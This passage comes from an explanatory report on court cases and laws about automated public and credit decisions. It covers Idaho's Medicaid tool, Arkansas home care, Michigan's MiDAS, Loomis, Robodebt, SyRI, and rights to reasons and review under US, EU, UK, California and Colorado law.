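| Risk of error and value of the safeguard | Assessors copied and added scores by hand, and nobody could prove a mistake without the booklet | Managers used their own judgement, so people had to guess what to prove |
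| Government's interest | The publisher feared lost sales and coaching, but the state could limit who saw which pages | Writing a definition would cost something but would make hearings quicker |
| Result | The state must allow it | The state must write one |

Both safeguards cost little compared with the harm that errors could do, so the weighing was fairly easy. Winmill also ordered the state to ensure that every participant had a competent person committed to helping with an appeal. Of the participants without a guardian, 859 did not live with a close relative, and the state paid no one specifically to help them appeal. This safeguard would probably cost much more than the other two. Winmill based it on earlier cases about vulnerable claimants and did not estimate its cost, although cost is part of the third factor.

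He then went further than Smith had to in Houston, holding that the tool's unreliability "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". He told the state to improve the tool and test it regularly. He wrote that he was not requiring perfection but did not say how low the error rate had to be.

The two rulings are hard to reconcile on how good a government score must be. One difference is that the Idaho tool had a clearer target, because a budget is too small if it does not pay for the care a person needs, so the state's own staff could estimate how often the tool failed. Winmill also treated unreliability as a flaw in how the state took benefits away, and did not ask whether the tool was rationally related to a legitimate aim. It might well have passed that test, since people with greater needs generally got larger budgets.

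### Enforcing the Idaho ruling

The state settled in 2016 and hoped to have a new tool within two years. The court later set a deadline of June 2022, which the state missed. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had compared three assessments, and the state had chosen the Supports Intensity Scale. Nobody had thought to ask whether participants could see the user's manual, and the publisher refused to provide it when the plaintiffs requested it.

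In 2023 another judge, Candy Dale, ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", as the ACLU of Idaho reports. The publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

Winmill held the state in contempt in his 2025 ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. He found that the state's choice of tool was reasonable, but that it had postponed the launch without asking the court for more time. He ordered the state to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He refused to let participants opt out of the old tool because he thought opt-outs would delay its replacement. After more than thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise settlements meant to reform whole departments.

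In the meantime, the settlement let people keep the budget they had before the tool if it was higher. But the tool that Winmill found unconstitutional in 2016 was still in use in 2025, and that November the ACLU of Idaho reported that the state still had no new system.

### Home care in Arkansas

In *How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled People's Constitutional Due Process Rights* (2021), the disability rights organisation DREDF lists three main arguments that lawyers use against such systems: that the agency gave people no proper notice or standard, that it adopted the software without consulting the public, and that its cuts could force disabled people into institutions, which would breach the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Idaho plaintiffs also made the third argument, but Winmill held that it depended on each person's circumstances and could not be settled for everyone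 at once. In Arkansas, plaintiffs won rulings on the first two.

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), and almost half of recipients lost hours. Seven of them said their care had fallen by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

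A federal court addressed notice first, ordering the state in November 2016 to explain cuts in plain terms, with specific references to the method and the person's health. The order helped people challenge their own results but let the state keep using the algorithm.

The seven recipients then sued in a state court over how the agency had adopted its rule. In May 2018 the court ruled that the agency's public notice had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The court barred the agency from using RUGs for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. This claim protected far more people than a challenge to one person's notice would have, because the programme had 8,800 recipients, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*.

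The protection did not last long. The agency obtained an emergency rule, and the trial judge held the agency in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt order. The agency then adopted a permanent rule that took effect in October 2018. The trial court found that the agency had adopted this rule properly and lifted its ban, so the Supreme Court dismissed what was left of the case in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The litigation gave the public a chance to comment, but no court decided whether RUGs measured anyone's need for care.

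In January 2019 the state introduced a different assessment. Three people who had received 30 to 33 hours of care a week lost some or all of it while their appeals were pending, although the rules required it to continue. The state said the cuts were a mistake and restored the care after two or three months, then argued that this left nothing for the court to decide. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022) because the state reassesses everyone each year with the same system, so the same thing could happen again.

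Sovereign immunity generally prevents people from suing a state for damages in federal court, so the plaintiffs sued individual officials instead. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by their lawyers, the state eventually paid almost $500,000 and agreed to improve its notices and appeals.

In August 2025 the same appeals court rejected, on immunity grounds, a Nebraska woman's suit over the letter that ended her Medicaid coverage, as ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim* reports. The court held that she had not alleged a continuing violation. The case did not involve an algorithm, but the ruling could also affect people who lose benefits through an automated decision. Unlike people in the Arkansas programme, who can point to next year's assessment, someone who has lost coverage altogether may have no future decision to challenge.

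### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to look for discrepancies in claimants' records and decide whether they had committed fraud. The program sent people a questionnaire and followed fixed rules. It could find that someone had committed fraud if they failed to return the form or chose certain answers, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The software was dangerous even without making predictions, because it could treat a failure to respond as proof of fraud.

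Justia's summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) describes how MiDAS immediately ended benefits and imposed heavy penalties, even on people who had never received any money. Most of them did not find out until it was too late to appeal. The agency did not answer calls, and it took money from people's wages and tax refunds. The state's Auditor General reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and concluded that 93% of them, about 20,000, did not involve fraud.

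The legal claim did not depend on the audit's findings about accuracy. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, let the case proceed because claimants said they had lost property without adequate notice or a hearing beforehand. On this reasoning, the agency would have owed them notice and a hearing even if most of its accusations had been correct. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later found that the forms did not mention that the agency suspected the recipients of fraud, but it left open what difference this had made to the individual plaintiffs.

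In a separate suit in the state's courts, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), claimants sought compensation under the due process guarantee in Michigan's own constitution. The state Supreme Court ruled four to three that they could seek damages, in a case that affected about 40,000 workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The Institute for Justice's guide to *Michigan* notes two exceptions, for rights that the constitution leaves to another branch of government to enforce and for wrongs that already have an adequate remedy.

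The state settled three months later. State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) also records an earlier ruling that limited the class to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. The ruling excluded some people whom MiDAS had falsely accused, because the agency had first taken their money before that date.

### Sentencing scores in Wisconsin

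In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a judge's use of the risk assessment tool COMPAS. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after the tool rated him high risk. He argued that he could not test the score because its maker kept the method secret, and that using it meant judging him by what groups of people had done.

The court rejected both arguments because Loomis could check the answers about himself that went into the score, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It held that a judge may consider such a score but may not let it determine the sentence. It also required reports that contain a score to warn about its limits, including that the method is secret and that some studies have raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders.

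In the Houston case, Smith described *Loomis* as a ruling about a score that was not the deciding factor. This distinction explains the different results only if judges can tell how much a score influenced them. A sentencing judge who has seen a high score may sincerely believe that the other facts would have led to the same sentence without it. Smith looked at what the district did with its scores over several years, which is better evidence of their influence than anyone's account of a single decision.

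Being able to check the inputs also protects people less than being able to check the result. If COMPAS had recorded Loomis's criminal history correctly but its developers had weighted it wrongly, he could not have discovered the error from the information he could see. The Houston teachers complained about this kind of hidden error and won on that point.

### Robodebt and SyRI

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed for a more basic reason. Welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the government took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no income. Averaging would show an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she would appear to have been overpaid.

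In 2019 the government accepted in the Federal Court that this method could not by itself establish a debt. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful claims at A$1.76 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Better notices would not have fixed the scheme, because it calculated something other than what the statute required. The error resembles the missing menu entry in Florida's online benefits form, but on a much larger scale.

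The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from many agencies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law authorizing it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not disclosed the model or the risk indicators, so neither the court nor the people affected could check whether the intrusion was justified or whether the system discriminated. The plaintiffs did not have to show that SyRI had flagged anyone wrongly. The decision goes further than the Houston ruling, in which secrecy mattered because it left teachers unable to protect their jobs.

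### Who bears the cost of a trade secret

Vendors often refuse to disclose how their software works. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sonia Katyal argues that this secrecy is one of the main obstacles to enforcing civil rights. She writes that courts too often deny defendants access to the code that produced evidence against them. She thinks legislators are unlikely to act soon and proposes stronger protection for employees who expose faulty systems. A whistleblower could reveal a fault that no claimant would find, but someone with 28 days to appeal can't count on a whistleblower coming forward in time.

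The Houston and Idaho courts dealt with the problem without forcing vendors to publish anything. Smith accepted that SAS could keep its secrets, but held that the district then could not use them to end people's careers. This puts the burden on the public body, which seems fair, since it chose the vendor and could have asked for access in the contract. In Idaho, however, the publisher withdrew, and people with disabilities waited years longer for a replacement. An agency can avoid this by settling what claimants may see before it buys the software.

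People also need to know about a system before they can challenge it. In March 2026 the digital rights group EFF (2026) sued the federal agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, for records of a trial in several states that uses AI to evaluate requests for medical care. EFF argues that such systems can delay or deny necessary treatment. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act, so even a complete victory would give it the records but not a ruling on whether the trial treats patients lawfully.

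### Whether administrative law needs new duties

The American courts all decided their algorithm cases under existing doctrine. Smith drew on a case about drug tests, Winmill applied *Mathews* and *Goldberg*, and the Arkansas court enforced an ordinary rule about public notice. This supports the view that existing administrative law is adequate for algorithms. But the courts checked very different things, and in most cases did not decide whether the algorithm's method was sound.

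| Case | What the court mainly checked | Ruling on the quality of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | Whether teachers could verify their scores | Good enough to be rational |
| Idaho | Notice, appeals and reliability | Too unreliable |
| Arkansas | Notice to recipients and to the public | None |
| Michigan | Notice and a hearing before penalties | None |
| *Loomis* | How the judge used the score | None, but reports must carry warnings |
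| Robodebt | Whether averaging could prove a debt | It could not |
| SyRI | Whether anyone could check the intrusion on privacy | None, because the model was secret |

Such a gap matters most when an agency explains a poor method clearly. If the agency sends good notices, consults the public and discloses its formula, the weak test of rationality may be the only protection left for the people it scores. The American benefits cases were also slow, and they began only after people had lost money or care.

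Federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, including 445 that they class as high-impact. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026), a law professor at Johns Hopkins, argues that the law needs new duties. The paper describes a trap in which agencies need technical expertise to solve complex problems, but that expertise makes them harder for courts and the public to oversee. Extra procedure has not solved this problem. One recent revision of an air pollution standard took three years and needed a 200-page introduction to change a single number.

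He makes three main proposals. Agencies would keep a dossier on every AI system they use in a decision, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. They would go through a new public process when an update changes a system so much that it amounts to a rule change. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, rather than to agency expertise in general.

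These duties would have addressed some of the failures in the earlier cases. Houston never audited its scores, which a dossier would have made obvious. Idaho would have had to record that nobody had recalibrated its tool. In Arkansas, the move from nurses to RUGs would presumably have needed a public process from the start. Caputo also expects audits to save effort, because one audit can support thousands of decisions, while a hearing settles only one.

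That saving is also the proposal's main weakness for the people affected. An audit mostly shows how a system performs across many cases, and a court that deferred to it might accept a budget tool that fails 10% of participants. Winmill refused to excuse such failures on the basis of average performance. Likewise, an audit of EVAAS would not have shown a Houston teacher whether SAS had used the right pupils' results to calculate their score. Audits could replace some litigation about whether a tool is fit to use, but claimants would still need a way to check their own scores.

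The rule about updates would be hard to apply too. Two equally accurate models can disagree about many individuals, but an agency might say that a retrained model is not materially different because its accuracy has not changed. A useful rule would have to depend on how many people's results an update changes. Caputo's framework is also designed mainly for federal agencies, while a school district and state governments ran the systems in Houston, Idaho, Arkansas and Michigan. States would have to adopt similar duties in their own laws to cover systems like those.

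## Legal rights to notice, reasons and review

The court cases were all about decisions by public bodies. A private lender owes a refused applicant only what statutes and regulations require, and these vary between countries and between American states. Suppose the woman with the 23% score has three complaints about her refusal:

- The missed payment in her file belongs to somebody with a similar name.
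- The lender has added purchases of generic brands to its formula and counts them against her.
- An equally accurate model would have approved her.

To fix the payment error, she needs to see her file and correct it. To object to the generic brands, she has to learn that they affected the decision, and someone must be willing to hear an argument that they shouldn't. She could discover the other model only if somebody had trained several and compared their results.

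### Disputes and reasons under American credit law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers the missed payment. When a lender refuses an applicant partly because of a credit report, it must tell her which bureau supplied the report. She then has 60 days to request a free copy, and she can dispute any item in it. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete any item that is wrong or that it cannot verify. This change would bring her score well below the threshold under the lender's original formula. But the Act does not require the lender to reopen her application, so she would have to apply again.

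She can use this kind of dispute only to challenge the file's accuracy, not to argue that an accurate item should not count.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 entitles a credit applicant to reasons if she is refused. The lender must tell her its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and if it refuses her, it must either give specific reasons or say that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, "failed to reach the qualifying score" is not a sufficient reason. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the lender must name factors that its system actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. For example, if buying generic brands was a main reason for the refusal, the lender would have to say so.

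The same commentary gives the example of a lender that refuses an applicant because of the age of their car. The lender must disclose that factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, but it need not explain how or why the factor counted against them. The woman could therefore learn that her groceries had counted against her and still have no right to a justification.

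Regulation B contains a test of whether a scoring system is sound, but the test applies only to systems that use age. A lender may score an applicant's age directly only if it built the system from data on real applicants, validated it by accepted statistical methods and rechecks it periodically. Even then, it may not count old age against anyone. The invented lender's formula ignores age, so the test doesn't apply to it. The formula might well have passed anyway, because the test is about how well a system predicts, and including a grocery habit can improve its predictions.

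Neither Act gives her a right to have a person reconsider the decision.

### Why discrimination law misses most arbitrary refusals

ECOA's main purpose is to stop lenders discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. It also protects people who have exercised certain credit rights in good faith, for example by disputing a bill. Unlike the others, this protection has nothing to do with a social group. Congress barred lenders from holding such disputes against applicants, whether or not people who dispute bills default more often, but it has not specifically barred them from considering grocery purchases.

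Discrimination law provides no remedy for most arbitrary refusals because a claim depends on a protected characteristic or a comparison between groups. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the lender, and its formula refuses 170 of each. An equally accurate model also refuses 170 of each, but 30 of the men and 30 of the women are different people. The choice of model then decides the result for 120 applicants, because each model refuses 60 people whom the other approves. Both models approve 66% of men and 66% of women, so an auditor who compared the sexes would find no fault with either. If the 120 people were also spread evenly by race and age, none of them would have a discrimination claim.

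Until recently, Regulation B gave some applicants an indirect way to challenge a senseless factor. If the generic-brand factor led the lender to refuse Black applicants more often, the lender could have to show that the factor met a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. This test is close to Creel and Hellman's question of whether the method serves the lender's own aim. But the lender had to justify the factor only if it hurt a protected group more than others.

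In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, published a final rule withdrawing this protection. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the rule removes the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from 21 July. The agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* calls the change a historic retreat from nearly 50 years of practice.

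The rule also weakens the ban on discouraging people from applying and practically ends special credit programmes run by for-profit lenders, according to NCLC, a consumer law organisation. None of these changes affects the duty to give reasons. A lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the rule. Mondaq notes that lenders still face disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, so someone refused a mortgage may have more protection than someone refused a personal loan.

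Some arguments support leaving the gap open. Discrimination law singles out characteristics that have shut people out of many areas of life, and a general ban on poor reasons would require judges to review lenders' ordinary credit decisions. Creel and Hellman's view that an isolated arbitrary refusal usually wrongs nobody also supports leaving the gap open, but their concern about systemic exclusion supports closing it. If most lenders refused the woman because of her groceries, the harm to her could be as great as if they had refused her because of her sex, but she would have a discrimination claim only if the reason was her sex.

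### Contesting a decision under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not they affect a protected group. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that the regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. Under guidelines from European regulators, human involvement must be more than token, so a lender can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve every score.

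A lender may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can insist on human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The woman could use these rights to argue that generic brands should not count. But Article 22 sets no standard for judging that argument. A reviewer could listen to her, confirm that people who buy generic brands default more often, and refuse her again.

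The first of two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and the bureau would not tell her how much weight it had given each fact. SCHUFA said it had only supplied information and the lender had made the decision. The court held in December 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the lender would have a duty to explain the score, even though it might not know how the bureau had reached it.

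This ruling makes little difference to the invented lender, which calculates its own scores. It matters more where one bureau supplies most lenders, because applicants can then complain directly to the bureau. When a lender combines a score with other evidence, the parties can still dispute how strongly it relied on the score.

The second ruling, C-203/22, concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides what the applicant may see. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian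 court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that met this standard.

The woman could therefore learn more in the EU than she could from an American refusal letter. The lender would probably have to show her how the missed payment and the generic brands affected the result, and she could have the record of that payment corrected under a separate article. The arrangement for trade secrets resembles the confidential review that Citron and Pasquale proposed, except that it starts only when someone asks for an explanation.

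The GDPR also requires a lender that makes such decisions on a large scale to assess the risks to people's rights beforehand, but it does not specifically require the lender to test whether each factor is relevant. German law went further at the time of the SCHUFA case, allowing businesses to use a score only if the data behind it were demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a recognised statistical method. Purchases of generic brands could have met even this standard if they predicted default. The German court that referred the case also doubted whether the GDPR let Germany set this rule.

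### The Uber fine

Uber received the largest penalty so far for breaking Article 22. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers' reviews were too low, and closed accounts permanently if the low reviews continued. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for these decisions, made from 2018 to 2022, and for not telling drivers enough about them.

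The authority objected to what *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, calls the "complete absence of human intervention". It did not need to show that Uber had misjudged anyone, because drivers were entitled to human involvement whether they had committed fraud or the software had wrongly suspected them. The Michigan fraud cases followed similar reasoning, but those claimants relied on a constitution that does not bind a private company such as Uber.

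Uber has stopped the practice but has appealed. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that a spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human reviews. The case also shows that enforcement can be slow. More than 170 French drivers complained through a human rights group in 2020, six years before the fine, which does not compensate them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the Dutch authority has held public consultations on what makes human intervention meaningful and on the right to an explanation.

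### The AI Act and the new credit directive

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It covers high-risk systems, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness, and it applies even if a person makes the final decision. An applicant who believes a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the lender what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article gives her no new right to correct data or have someone review the decision, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the explanation.

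The Act also requires some testing. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and before lenders first use a credit-scoring system, they must assess how it could affect fundamental rights. These duties are closer to what Citron and Pasquale wanted than an individual's right to complain is, but they focus on discrimination and accuracy.

As adopted, the Act made Article 86 apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, possibly until December 2027 for credit scoring. Those rules include the definition of a high-risk system, on which Article 86 depends, so postponing them could mean that the right covers few decisions until then.

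The Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. European regulators read the current text as a ban with exceptions, and the new wording would list the cases in which companies may decide automatically. A lender could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The woman would keep her right to contest the refusal, but the lender could more easily justify automating the decision.

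The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit may help a loan applicant more than Article 22 of the GDPR, because its protections don't depend on the decision being fully automated. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the applicant can ask for an explanation, give her point of view and request a review. Member states were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

The directive also requires a lender to use relevant and accurate information about the applicant's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and bars it from taking information from social networks. These limits give her a better argument about the generic brands than any other law discussed here. The lender could say that groceries are an expense, and she could reply that the amount she spends may be relevant but the brand is not. A court would then have to decide whether a fact is relevant just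 because it predicts default.

### The British alternative

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Companies may now make significant automated decisions without fitting them into one of the EU's three exceptions, unless the decisions use especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Companies must still tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

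The woman's position is much the same as it would be under EU law, because an EU lender can often rely on the contract exception. The change matters more for companies, such as most credit bureaus, that have neither a contract with the person nor their consent. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account, but it does not bind them because it came after Britain left the EU.

### California's exemption for financial data

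California's new rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only if software makes the decision without human involvement. A decision falls outside the rules if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

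Where the rules apply, a person can learn what the system is for, how it processed her data, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The business must also let people either opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Before using such a system, the business must assess whether the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits.

The refused borrower may get none of this, because the rules belong to California's general privacy law, which exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law and much of the data covered by credit reporting law. Although the California rules mention lending, they probably don't cover most of a bank's loan files. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) points out that Colorado's law covers data that California's rules exempt.

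They do more for job applicants, and one exception includes a rare test of the system's quality. An employer need not offer an opt-out or appeal if it uses the system solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This gives employers a reason to gather evidence that their software works. The test still concerns the employer's aim, so a factor that seems irrelevant to the applicants themselves could pass if it helps predict performance.

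### Colorado's retreat from testing

Of the American laws discussed here, Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closest to requiring companies to look for faults in their systems. It would have made businesses run risk-management programmes, assess the impact of high-risk systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state postponed it twice. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department intervened (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). On 27 April a federal court temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

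On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk notes that it drops the impact assessments, the risk-management programmes and the duty of reasonable care. The bill does not require anyone to test a score for discrimination or arbitrariness.

The Act gives the woman the following rights:

- a notice that the lender uses software in its decisions;
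- a plain description, within 30 days of the refusal, of the decision and the software's role in it;
- on request, the name of the system and the types and sources of data that it used;
- a way to correct inaccurate data;
- meaningful human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The lender can combine the description with the letter it already sends under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The right to correct data expressly excludes opinions, predictions and scores. A loan applicant could have a wrongly recorded missed payment removed, but would have to request a review to have the refusal reconsidered.

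The Act defines that review in unusual detail. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, look at the available primary evidence and understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer also may not "default to the system output". But the Act doesn't define "commercially reasonable". If the invented lender paid $150 per review and all 340 people it refuses out of every 1,000 applicants asked for one, it would spend $51,000, or about 11% of its $450,000 gain. The lender might call this unreasonable, although some reviews would find good borrowers it had wrongly refused.

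The state attorney general must adopt rules to fill such gaps before the Act takes effect. A first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), was published in August and would have given consumers more than the Act expressly does. It would have required the principal reasons for a refusal and, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), allowed people to obtain the scores and inferences about them. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes further provisions on reviewers' independence, deadlines and pausing a decision during a review.

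A revised draft followed on 6 October, and Crenshaw (2026) set out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The draft still treated a person's final score as personal data that she could demand to see. Crenshaw warned that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates, which is also a risk of Citron and Pasquale's interactive modelling. He also objected to making lenders name each source of their data, including data brokers, and argued that categories of sources should be enough.

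Crenshaw's most interesting objection is to the draft's test for whether a score influenced a decision. The draft presumes that it did if the decision-maker saw the score and the outcome agreed with it, unless the business can show otherwise. Crenshaw replied that a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but *Loomis* helps explain why a regulator would want the presumption. An applicant cannot prove what a loan officer was thinking, while the lender can at least record what the officer considered.

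Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at a hearing on 26 October asked for more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations called for stronger rules. The xAI case challenged the 2024 Act, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that it could also delay the replacement. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the litigation was continuing and that enforcement remained suspended.

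Even if the Act takes effect on time, the woman cannot sue under it, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, a business that can fix a violation will usually get 60 days to do so before any enforcement action. The legislature set aside $46,190 for enforcement in the first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". An inadequate letter to one borrower is unlikely to meet that description, though she keeps whatever rights she has under other laws.

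The Act takes a small step towards dealing with updated models by requiring vendors to tell their clients about any update likely to materially affect the system's outputs. This could cover a retrained model that is as accurate as before but refuses different people. However, the vendor would notify the lender, not the applicants. The duty would not apply to a lender that builds a model only for its own use, because such a lender does not count as a developer.

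### The same refusal under each law

The table shows what the woman would get under each law, assuming the lender's decision was fully automated and Colorado's Act takes effect as written.

| | Correcting data | Reasons | Human review | Discrimination testing | Check on whether factors are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit statutes | Yes, through the credit bureau | The main factors, but not why they counted | No | No general duty to test | Only a test of the whole system, if it scores age |
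| GDPR | Yes | How her data led to the result | Yes, under the contract or consent exception | A general assessment of risks to rights | She can contest a factor, but there is no set standard |
| EU AI Act | No new right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No new right | Yes, once the rules on high-risk systems apply | Developers need relevant training data, but she has no right to challenge a factor |
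| EU credit directive | No new right | An explanation of the assessment | Yes | No specific duty | Information must be relevant to her finances |
| United Kingdom | Yes | As under the GDPR | Yes | A general assessment of risks to rights | As under the GDPR |
| California's rules | No new right | The system's logic and output, unless the data are exempt | An opt-out or appeal, unless the data are exempt | A risk assessment centred on privacy | No test for lending |
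| Colorado | Yes, but not the score | The software's role, with more under the draft rules | If commercially reasonable | No | No |

American federal law handles the wrong payment at least as well as the other laws do. It sets a deadline for the investigation and requires the bureau to delete anything it cannot verify, so the woman does not have to prove that the payment was somebody else's. EU law would help her more if she wanted to object to the generic brands, because she could ask for a review and argue that the lender should not have used them.

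Wherever she lived, she would be unlikely to learn about the model that would have approved her. A lender could train only one model, comply with every law in the table and never find out that another model would have approved her. Even under Frohnapfel and colleagues' reading of the AI Act, she would have no right to see conflicting predictions about her.

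## Whether appeals and human review catch arbitrary decisions

Under several of these laws, the woman with the 23% score could ask a person to review the decision to refuse her. The review can help only if she has evidence to show the reviewer and the reviewer is able and willing to depart from the score. Some faults are easy to prove with the right record, but others are almost impossible to detect from a single file.

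Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. They require only the first, which means showing a serious possibility of error. They also note that developers and institutions must show that a system is reliable overall, while the person it scores has to find the error in her own case.

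### Four grounds of appeal

Leaving the applicant to find the error makes sense only for some faults. The table covers four grounds on which the woman might appeal. Its last column is a proposal for who should bear the burden of proof, usually whoever can get the evidence more easily.

| Ground | Record she needs | Who can detect the fault | Who should bear the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data: the missed payment is not hers | The facts in her file and where they came from | She can, once she sees the file | The lender or credit bureau, once she disputes an item |
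| Wrong inference from right data: she missed the payment only because her bank's systems failed | Which facts counted against her, and how much | She can, because she knows what the file leaves out | She supplies the new fact, and the lender must then say why it changes nothing |
| Irrelevant factor: she buys generic brands | Every factor the system used | She can if the lender discloses it, and otherwise an auditor | The lender, because it chose the factor |
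| An equally good model would approve her | Other models' results for her file | The lender, or a tester with its data | The lender, because she cannot train models |

The simplest case is wrong data. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. The easiest remedy is to show her the record and ask whether it is right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) also proposes letting people run corrected facts through the model a limited number of times, so Aisha could learn whether a correction was worth pursuing.

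A wrong inference is harder to prove because everything in the file is true. Huang and Grote's example is Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue. The pattern holds for most vegans, who may get too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia and tends to have too much. Even if the model is right 95% of the time, he has good reason to think it is wrong about him.

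Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts "overruling evidence". They prove that if predictions are the best possible for the information available, adding information cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions. This is a good argument for hearing people out. But in practice the lender has no data on borrowers whose bank's systems failed, so the woman has to persuade someone that the failure makes her a safer borrower than she looks.

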